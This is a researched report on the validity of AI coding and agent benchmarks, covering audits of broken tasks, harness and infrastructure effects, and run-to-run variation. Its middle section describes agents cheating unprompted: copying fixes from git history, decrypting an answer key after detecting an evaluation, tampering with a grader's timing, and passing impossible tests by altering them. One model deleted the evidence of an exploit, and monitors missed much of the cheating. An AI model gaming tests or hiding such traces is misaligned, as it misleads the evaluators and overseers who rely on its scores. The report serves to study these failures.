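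These numbers are best treated as rough. The judge was a model, and people didn't check its verdicts. The audit covered only 30 tasks, or 4% of the public set, and a bad test can affect all 30 trials of a task, so the 900 trials contain much less information than 900 independent ones would. Datacurve also had an interest in the result, since it published the audit to launch DeepSWE, a competing benchmark for which it reported errors in only 1.4% of trials. But it released its data and the agents' records, so others can check the work.

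### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a larger review. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish unfair gaps in the instructions from gaps a programmer could fill from the project's conventions. A researcher read the agents' summaries and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken.

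Experienced software engineers separately reviewed the same 286 tasks, with five engineers on each, and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of all 731 tasks. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. The true share could be higher, because neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. It could also be lower, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have made them more likely to call a task broken in their final label.

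OpenAI sorted the problems into four types. One type, also found in Verified, is overly strict tests, which reject solutions that differ from the original in ways that don't matter. Datacurve had found a Pro task whose tests import a private helper function by a name that exists only in the original programmer's code. An agent that solved the problem without that helper failed the tests.

Underspecified prompts leave out something that the tests require. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the security scanner vuls. The instructions tell the agent to use the name of an application's folder if it can't find a better name. Two agent setups did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expects "Sample".

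Low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass. In a task from flipt, an agent has to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests check only how the code handles errors, so functions that never store or retrieve anything pass.

Misleading prompts tell the agent to do something that the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task from the book catalogue Open Library where the instructions call for one space but the hidden test requires two.

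OpenAI found far fewer lenient tests than the February critic did. Low coverage was the main fault in 4.1% of the public tasks according to its agents, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Datacurve also counted more wrongly rejected solutions than wrongly accepted ones. One likely reason is that the critic read the tests to find faulty solutions they would accept, while Datacurve counted errors in actual trials. A capable agent will often build a feature properly even if no test checks it, so a lenient test may do little harm. OpenAI's filter also used records of failed attempts, which are more likely to expose a strict test than a lenient one.

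On July 8, OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro. It released its model GPT-5.6 Sol the same week, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' code histories.

Aggarwal and Hu later applied their two judges to Pro and flagged 35% of the public tasks. They counted only tests that were too strict, so their figure measures something narrower than the engineers' 34.1%. They also had no set of Pro tasks known to be fair, so they couldn't estimate how often the judges wrongly flagged a fair task.

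### When the top score exceeds the share of sound tasks

According to OpenAI, the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, so the top agent must have passed some broken tasks. The best score on Verified later also exceeded what an agent could get from the sound tasks alone, reaching 97.0% by September 2026 in runs published in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Vals AI then stopped running the benchmark on new models. The table shows how many flawed tasks the top agent must have passed in each case.

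| Benchmark and audit | Tasks judged flawed | Remaining tasks | Top score | Flawed tasks the top agent must have passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, February 2026 | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 80.9% | Possibly none |
| Verified, September 2026 (same audit) | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 97.0% | At least 67 |
| Pro, agents' count | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 80.3% | At least 56 |
| Pro, engineers' count | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 80.3% | At least 105 |

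Lenient tests explain only some of these passes. The engineers named low test coverage as the main fault in about 69 Pro tasks. Even if the top agent passed all of those, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks with a different main fault. Using the agents' count instead of the engineers', that minimum is 26.

Aggarwal and Hu list three ways an agent can pass a test with an unstated requirement. It can guess the missing detail, work it out from the rest of the code, or remember it from training. An agent with internet access can also look it up. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the Pro tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of those tasks once they blocked the site.

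An agent that passes by working out a detail from a project's conventions has passed legitimately, even if the test is stricter than it should be, because that is part of a programmer's job. Some tasks that auditors call broken are probably like this. At least 90% of the top entries passed four Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged, apparently because agents tend to make the same choices as the original programmers. But passes that rely on memory or copying are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a new problem.

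A top score above the share of sound tasks includes passes on tasks that auditors considered unfair or too easy to pass. This doesn't prove that the agent cheated, or that its real ability is below its score. If a company's model gains another three points, the model might be better at programming or better at anticipating what the hidden tests require.

The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% also reflects both better models and changes in the test setup. GPT-5 scored 23.3% on a medium reasoning setting, with Deng and colleagues limiting it to 50 turns and $2 per task. On a high setting, it scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in a run without the cost limit. The 80.3% appears to come from Anthropic. Wombatech, a website that tracks benchmark results, attributes it to the company's June launch table for Claude Fable 5, whose scores Anthropic produced with its own harness.

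Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 61.5% as the highest score in Scale AI's own runs, for a model called Muse Spark 1.1. That is below even the engineers' estimate of the share of sound tasks. The puzzling score above the ceiling therefore comes from a company's reported results for its own model, not from Scale AI's leaderboard.

### Scale AI's revision

In October 2026, researchers from the AI companies Scale AI and Reflection AI published a revised version of the benchmark. Jeff Da co-led both the original and the revision. The researchers repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and dropped 89, changing or removing 66% of the set. They mention OpenAI's estimate of 30% but do not dispute it.

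The 66% includes many tasks whose problems don't closely match OpenAI's categories, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI missed half of the broken tasks. In 228 of the repaired tasks, the main problem was in the grading software or the environment, such as a grader that could run out of time or memory because it ran an entire project's tests when it needed only a few. Tests required something the instructions didn't state in 141 tasks, contradicted the instructions in 15, and were too weak in 34. These three categories are the closest to OpenAI's, and together they make up 190 tasks, or 26% of the set, close to the 27.4% that OpenAI's agents and researcher had found. The definitions differ, and the two groups may not have picked the same tasks, but the similar totals make it less likely that OpenAI exaggerated the problem.

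The repairs also directly tested whether the instructions had been holding agents back. To check a repair, Dan and colleagues gave the edited instructions to an engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution, and kept the edit only if the engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 were tasks that every agent setup they tried had failed before the repairs. Afterwards, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18. In the vuls task, the repair was an instruction to remove ".app" from the name.

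Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks when Dan and colleagues cut the agent off from the internet and graded its work in a fresh copy of the environment. Current agents can evidently solve most of the tasks that had looked too hard for earlier ones. It is harder to say how much of that result reflects skill, because the fixes were public before the models were trained. The precautions stop an agent from looking up a fix during the test, but it could still remember one from training.

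## Do models cheat on tests without being told to?

In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, agents sometimes cheated without being asked to. They found a task's answer and submitted it, or got the grader to pass work that didn't meet the requirements. Reported rates range from 0% to 100% of a model's trials, and the highest come from a single task or from tests that researchers designed to tempt an agent to cheat.

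Looking up an answer and fooling a grader damage a score in different ways. A copied reference solution is correct, so even good tests will pass it, and the failure is one of task validity. An agent that fools the grader hasn't done the task at all, so outcome validity fails. (A model may also have learned an answer in training, the contamination that OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified, but then it has no need to search.)

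### How training can reward both

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for programming. The agents use tools to work on software tasks over many steps, and the reward depends on whether the tests pass, with an adjustment for efficiency.

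In training, a copied fix that passes the tests earns at least as much reward as one the agent worked out, and it probably takes fewer steps. A trick that makes the tests report success also earns the reward. If the training tasks allow either shortcut, a model can learn to take it and may then do the same in an evaluation. This explanation is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the cheating itself, because outsiders can sometimes read a model's trials but rarely see its training tasks.

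### The fixes that IQuest-Coder copied

IQuestLab released IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of open models for programming, around the start of 2026. The lab initially reported that a model with 40 billion parameters scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. That would have put a fairly small model ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best score at the time, 80.9%.

Wang and colleagues report that the model copied about a quarter of its correct answers. Programmers keep a record of every change to a project, and each SWE-bench task is supposed to include that record only up to just before the fix. The copy of the benchmark that IQuestLab used also included the later changes. The model read through them, found the original programmer's fix and submitted it.

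IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, as aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* explains. The model card, IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Instruct*, now gives the lower figure and, near the top, a clarification about performance. The correction was only 5.2 points, but it changed the comparison that had attracted attention. In Yang and colleagues' March table, the model is level with Gemini 3 Pro and just behind GPT-5.1 (76.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%).

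Outsiders could find the problem because IQuestLab had published the records of its trials. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, saw this openness as a reason to assume an honest oversight. Another agreed that it was probably an oversight, but thought the researchers would have caught it immediately if they had read any of the output. The benchmark's maintainers had also made a mistake. A member of the SWE-bench team wrote in another Hacker News thread that they had thought their code hid the later history, and called the failure "a classic bug". They had fixed it, but IQuestLab's copy was out of date.

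### Look-ups by Claude, Gemini and GPT models

Agents could also copy fixes from a project's history on SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve, the startup whose audit of Pro found many grading errors, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each did this in more than 12% of the trials it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The rate for Gemini models was about 1%, and Datacurve found no cases among the GPT models.

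James Shi, an engineer at Datacurve, gave higher figures for Claude in a conference talk, published as AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026). He said Opus 4.6 tried to recover the fix 25% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 18% of the time. A blog post by tokenkarma gives the same two numbers as shares of passing trials, which makes more sense. If 12% of all trials involved copying, those trials would make up 25% of the passes for a model that passed about half its trials, and 18% for one that passed two-thirds.

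Datacurve ran each model configuration only 90 times, so 12% is about 11 trials. With three trials per task, those 11 could have come from as few as four tasks. Still, a gap between 12% and zero matters when comparing models, because unequal rates of undeserved passes can reverse their ranking.

Datacurve ran these trials itself, so they don't show that the scores Anthropic published for the two models contain copied fixes. That depends on how Anthropic set up and screened its own runs. Evaluators can prevent this kind of copying. Epoch AI, a research group that runs SWE-bench Verified itself, deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off the agent's network access. Datacurve also trimmed the history in version 1.1 of its own benchmark.

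### Answers on the web

Evaluators can't cut off the network when the task is to search the web. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 trials. For three of the benchmarks, they had a language model search 1,634 trial records for signs of shortcuts and other problems, then checked by hand a sample of what it flagged.

One of the three was AssistantBench, which gives agents errands that take several steps on the web. In eight cases, an agent found the reference answer, either in a copy of the benchmark's data on the website Hugging Face or in a research paper. Some agents also improved their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search. Eight cases are few for a collection of that size, but the scores alone would not have revealed them.

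Kapoor and colleagues found a leak in the records that no model had caused. One harness for τ-bench's airline tasks included worked examples to guide the agent, and some of these were actual tasks from the benchmark. The researchers had already paid for the runs when they discovered this, and they threw out the results.

BrowseComp is a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and its answer key is encrypted. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out during the test that it was probably being evaluated, identified BrowseComp as the source of the question and decrypted the answers. The entry warns that such behaviour undermines the integrity of evaluations.

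The effect on the published scores was tiny. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 records that an improved system for detecting cheating flagged three more answers in the model's best BrowseComp run. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version of the test where several agents work together, the new system flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the pages with the leaks and reran those questions, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. It had already made a similar correction on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where three missed cases lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. Anthropic calls the BrowseComp cases "unintended solutions", and they may include answers that the model just happened to come across.

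### How many copied answers would have been right anyway?

A copied answer raises a score only if the agent would otherwise have failed. Three cases allow a rough estimate of how often that happens.

| Case | Answers copied or leaked | Still correct without the leak | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench Verified | About 100 | About 75 | About 75% |
| A frontier model on SWE-Bench Pro, with GitHub blocked for the second run | 351 | 237 | 68% |
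| Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, several agents | 11 | 8 | 73% |

The IQuest row is an inference. A score of 81.4% is 407 tasks out of 500, so about 100 of them were copies, but the corrected score is only 26 tasks lower. If the other results stayed the same in the second run, the model passed about 75 of the copied tasks again. Dan and colleagues reported the Pro figures when they revised the benchmark.

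In all three cases, the models passed again on between two-thirds and three-quarters of the copied answers when retested. Subtracting every copied answer from a score would therefore lower it too much. At the same rate, the Claude models in Datacurve's trials may have gained three or four points from copying, rather than the full 12. But the models may have passed some of the retests from memory.

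### Fooling the grader

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with the software that scored their work. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as reward hacking in more than 30% of evaluation runs by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other accounts tie o3's behaviour to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks such as making a training program run faster. In one case, o3 tampered with how the scoring software measured time. The 30% figure is best read as a rate for that kind of task rather than for everything METR tested, and it is weak evidence of how often the same models would cheat when fixing an ordinary bug.

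A later independent experiment, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, shows how much the task and the wording can matter. On RE-Bench's training-speed task, a language-model judge found reward hacking in all ten of o3's runs. Clarifying the instructions didn't help, but adding an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the count to three in ten. This was a one-week project on one task, so the exact rates mean little, but the result supports METR's observation that o3 reward hacked without prompting.

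Proving that an agent fooled a grader is usually hard, because someone has to read the work and judge whether it meets the requirements. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making the tasks impossible. They took problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming exercises, and had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the problem descriptions. In one exercise, the correct result for a certain input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The researchers instructed the agent to follow the description over the tests and not to change the tests. An agent that obeyed would fail, so they counted every pass as a cheat.

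They made two versions of each set. One changes a single expected result. The other keeps the original test and adds a second that contradicts it, so no honest program can satisfy both. GPT-5's rate depended enormously on the version and the conditions:

| Tasks | Conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one changed result | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 54% |
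| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Option to report a broken task and stop | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one changed result | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Loose instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 1% |

The 54% is clearer evidence of cheating than the 76% that became the headline number. When only one result has changed, an agent might treat the test as the better guide to what the user wants and write code that produces the new result. That goes against the instructions, but a programmer might do it in good faith. Zhong and colleagues checked that the original fix failed the altered SWE-bench tests, but this doesn't rule out another reasonable fix that would pass. When two tests contradict each other, an agent can pass both only by changing the tests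 or writing code that behaves differently for each.

The setup contributed to the cheating. The agents could read and edit the tests, and they got up to ten submissions with feedback on what had failed. Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. The ordinary SWE-bench also hides its tests, so these results don't show that 76%, or even 54%, of GPT-5's passes on it were false.

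In Datacurve's trials, GPT models never copied a fix, while Claude models did so regularly. But on ImpossibleBench's contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50%. These are different generations of models, but the results suggest that a model family can avoid one kind of shortcut and still take another, so a single "cheating rate" for a company's models would be misleading.

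Agents also cheat in ordinary evaluations, in ways that look less deliberate. Kapoor and colleagues found several cases of agents writing plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests, instead of computing them. These cases were on SciCode, which asks for scientific programs, and CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research.

All the models in METR's and Zhong and colleagues' tests date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them. Newer models may cheat more or less. More capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Evidence from 2026 shows that the behaviour has continued, but it doesn't include a comparable rate. Datacurve's look-ups and Anthropic's corrections both involve models from 2026. Wang and colleagues also mention Anthropic's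 account of its model Mythos Preview deleting the evidence of an exploit after using it.

### Is it cheating if no rule forbids it?

Programmers routinely read a project's history, and doing so isn't normally considered cheating. If the evaluator leaves the fix in the history and the instructions don't put it off limits, an agent that finds it has broken no stated rule. Shi similarly describes Claude's look-ups as part of a habit of exploring everything in its environment. On this view, whoever prepared the files is at fault.

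That is a fair defence of the model, and "cheating" may be too strong a word for these cases, but that doesn't make the score valid. A programmer fixing a new bug can't look up the solution in a later version of the project, so an agent's success by that method is no evidence of how it would do on real work. The same is true of finding an answer key on Hugging Face, which only helps with benchmark questions.

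The defence also doesn't cover the other cases. Encryption on an answer key is a fairly clear sign that test-takers aren't supposed to use it. ImpossibleBench's strict instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and GPT-5 still cheated to pass more than half of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. The wording of ImpossibleBench's prompts did make a difference, though. One of the loose prompts for LiveCodeBench asked agents to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a pass was hardly disobedient. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time with another prompt, which asked them only to follow the description and leave the tests alone.

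### Can a company screen its own scores?

Anthropic screened its results before publishing them, its errors were much smaller than IQuestLab's, and it disclosed the corrections within about a month. But unless readers of a system card can see the trials, as they could with IQuestLab's, they have to trust the company's screening.

Screening will probably miss some cheating at any company. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on trials that were certain to involve cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the code is longer and spread over several files. Cheating would be even harder to detect if the agent removed its traces, as Mythos Preview did.

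How a company treats a flagged answer also affects the result. Anthropic counted flagged answers as wrong in its single-agent BrowseComp score, which is stricter than rerunning the questions, as it did for the multi-agent score. Either method is defensible, but a comparison between models is fair only if the evaluator uses the same one for all of them. Anthropic rechecked only its highest-scoring single-agent configuration, so the others may still include answers that the new system would flag.

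## How much of a score comes from the test setup rather than the model?

How an evaluator treats suspicious answers is only one of many choices that affect an agent's score. Besides supplying tools, the harness controls how much of a long task stays in the model's memory. The evaluator also chooses how much the model reasons before acting, how much time and text it may use, how powerful the machine is, how many attempts count and which version of the grader to run. A score therefore reflects both the model and the test setup. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that Claude Opus 5 scores 26.9% on the AutomationBench benchmark in Anthropic's launch table and 50.3% in Meta's.

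### Harnesses and time limits

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the command-line benchmark. One was Codex, which OpenAI makes for its own models, and the other was Terminus-2, a basic harness from the benchmark's developers. With the same OpenAI model, switching from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by as much as 29.9 points (for GPT-5.4 mini). The full-sized GPT-5.4 lost about 20 points.

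Most of this was a difference in speed. Every task has a time limit, and across all the agents in the study, more than half of the failed trials had run out of time. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, GPT-5.4's gap closed and GPT-5.4 mini's shrank to 5 points. Slowness matters to someone waiting, but the original scores made it look as if the models couldn't do the tasks. Some smaller open models also solved more tasks with a longer limit, but they levelled off well below GPT-5.4.

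The choice of harness can also make a large difference on SWE-bench Verified. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the open model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with a minimal harness and 34.9% with the R2E-Gym harness. Both figures are averages of ten runs, so luck can't explain the gap.

These are probably extreme cases. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses that programmers use for real work: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also reran the same combinations unchanged, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Four of the models attempted a larger set of 447 tasks, and the data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points between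 harnesses in eight of the twelve comparisons.

Liu and Han found exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't let the model continue replies cut off by a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. No harness was best for every model, so a harness that helps one company's model may hurt another's.

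The large and small effects are consistent if the large losses come from harnesses that don't suit the benchmark or the model. Terminus-2 was too slow for the time limit, and R2E-Gym's users had trained a different model in it. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Among harnesses that work properly, the choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of harness. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

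### The machine

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that varied only the computing resources. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's engineers had been stopping any trial that exceeded it, even briefly, and noticed that their scores didn't match the official leaderboard, where enforcement is more lenient. They then tested one Claude model in one harness at six levels, from strict enforcement to no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

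Giving agents up to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes. The share of trials lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could now use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out.

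In one task, an agent has to fit a Bayesian network, which represents how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing many standard data-science packages, which uses up the memory under a strict limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less. A strict limit therefore favours models that happen to use little memory, while a generous one favours models that make good use of memory-intensive tools. Either could be reasonable to test, but the memory limit changes which one the score reflects.

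The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Its engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they didn't measure this.

Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks are counted toward a score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. Counting the missing 23 as failures would lower a score of 70% to 66.8%.

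### Reasoning effort and retries

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to make setups more uniform. Their software runs trials in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and records each agent's actions and costs. They spent about $40,000 on 21,730 trials across nine benchmarks, which covered programming, web use, science and customer service. Before HAL, only two of these benchmarks had results for four or more of the tested models in the same harness.

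The researchers also tested whether models do better when they reason more. They ran three Claude models with no extended reasoning and at a high setting, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high settings. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy "in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. If the setting made no difference, the higher one would score better in no more than about half the comparisons, so 15 out of 36 is weak evidence of harm. The result does show that extra reasoning didn't reliably help these agents. The models date from 2025, and the high setting gave Claude only 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) to reason with, so newer models with more reasoning tokens may behave differently.

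Retries have a larger and more predictable effect. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, ten times on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. From the same trials, they calculated that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A company could truthfully report any of these numbers. The 34.4% figure is relevant to users who accept whatever the agent produces, the 52.9% figure to those who can recognise a correct solution among five, and the 15.5% figure to those who need the agent to work every time.

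### Conversations that the grader skipped

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in HAL that using a general-purpose harness lowers accuracy. Their "Generalist" harness, which works on several benchmarks, usually did worse than harnesses built for one. On τ-bench's airline tasks, it scored 13 points lower than a harness called Tool-Calling. The comparison covers nine models and the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database.

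*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced that gap to the grading. Liu worked from HAL's published records, without running any agents. In τ-bench, the grader compares databases only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often finished its work, sent the customer one last message and exited before the customer could end the conversation. The grader then never ran, and the software stored the trial with a reward of zero, the same as a failure.

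The grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's trials but only 51% of the Generalist's. Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in a copy of the airline database and graded the result by the benchmark's own rule. Across all its runs, the Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%. Tool-Calling's barely changed, so the two agents tied instead of being 13 points apart. The correction was especially large for o4-mini, whose accuracy with the Generalist rose from 18% to 38%, compared with 41% with Tool-Calling.

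The tie is fair under τ-bench's rules, but those rules are generous. Most of the new passes came on tasks that only require reading the database, which any agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's accuracy rose less, from 28% to 33%. Those gains are solid because the agent made the required change itself in all 23 newly passing trials. The regrading therefore removes the evidence of a penalty on this benchmark, but it doesn't show that agents serve customers equally well with both harnesses.

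Results from two other benchmarks, which Liu didn't regrade, still support HAL's broader conclusion. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

### Double-counted costs and changing graders

HAL also reports the cost of each run so that readers can judge whether a higher score is worth the money. Liu checked 134 runs and found that the reported cost was exactly double the correct amount in 70 and correct in 46. The doubling occurred because two layers of software, one inside the other, each logged the same model call, and HAL's software added up both entries.

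The cost error depended on the harness and on which company provided the model, so it made some agents look too expensive relative to others. If it had doubled every cost, the comparisons would still have held. The HAL leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, a plausible price for 50 tasks, but Liu calculates that it cost $74.99.

HAL's records of what agents did contained a third error. τ-bench's grader carries out the reference solution to find out what the database should look like, and the records listed those steps as the agent's own. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed a complete, correct solution.

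Liu reported the three errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7, HAL's maintainers replied that they had reproduced all of them. They had also added warnings to the leaderboard, including one that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound. The scores and costs had not changed by early November.

New versions of a grader can also change scores. On τ²-bench, an announced correction to the grading of banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Another change caused errors when Liu regraded four old files of telecom trials with the new version. The grader failed to detect how the agents had run and rebuilt the environment without some of the tools, which lowered the scores by 59 to 82 points. It printed warnings about individual steps but still finished and reported a score.

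Liu argues that such errors are likely elsewhere, because other leaderboards combine logging, grading and storage software in the same way. That is plausible, but two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. HAL could easily have exposed the largest error by printing, beside each result, the share of trials that its grader had scored. For the Generalist, that share was 51%.

### Random variation

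Two evaluators with identical setups will still get different scores. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and treat those tasks as independent random draws from a large pool of similar ones. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the agent's true rate on the whole pool, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 89) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction, from 50% to 70%. In reality, developers pick tasks deliberately, so this is only an approximation.

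The 5 points combine uncertainty about the choice of tasks with variation between repeated runs. An agent that always solves the same 60% of the tasks and fails the rest would get the same score on every run, but it might score 55% or 65% on another 89 tasks from the pool. If an agent instead had a 60% chance of solving each task, its score would vary from run to run, and all 5 points would come from luck in the attempts. Real agents are somewhere between these two cases.

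Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs. They tested three models in two harnesses, each at two randomness settings, and ran every combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best of ten identical runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even with the models' deliberate randomness turned off, because small numerical differences in a model's calculations can still change which word it produces.

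A one-word difference between two runs can be enough to change whether a model solves a task. In a Django task, two runs of the same model began with 93 identical tokens. Then one planned to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task. Longer tasks leave more room for runs to diverge. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model started a task from the same state each time but scored 0 in one run and 0.679 in another, out of a maximum of 1.

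Repeating runs reduces only one of the two kinds of uncertainty. For Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, the rough split is:

| Source of uncertainty | After one run | After averaging ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Choice of the 500 tasks | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Both together | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |

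Which kind of variation matters depends on the claim. A company that says its model can fix most software bugs is generalising beyond the benchmark, so it has to account for how the choice of tasks affects the score. If it says only that its model beat a rival on these 500 tasks, it just has to account for variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of variation they measured, evaluators need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference.

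Few leaderboards come close to that. HAL's airline page lists one run of 50 tasks per row, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The top eight rows range from 48% to 56%, a difference of four tasks.

### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can allow for these effects only if they know the setup. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, became interested in the problem when two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what was supposedly the same model. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, the two researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite.

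They then scored the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight agentic and four static, such as MMLU. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for what it disclosed in each of five areas: the version of the benchmark and grader, the harness, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. The agentic papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20, and AgentBench scored highest among the agentic papers, at 0.70.

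None of the eight agentic papers reported what it cost to run the models or gave a permanent identifier for the environment's software. Several instead gave a label that the maintainers could later attach to a different version, so someone repeating the test might unknowingly use another environment.

The agentic papers averaged lower than the static ones mainly because of their scores for costs, versions and failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness category, which doesn't apply to static tests, pulled the agentic average down. But the agentic papers averaged 0.44 on the harness, and leaving that category out would lower their overall average to 0.36.

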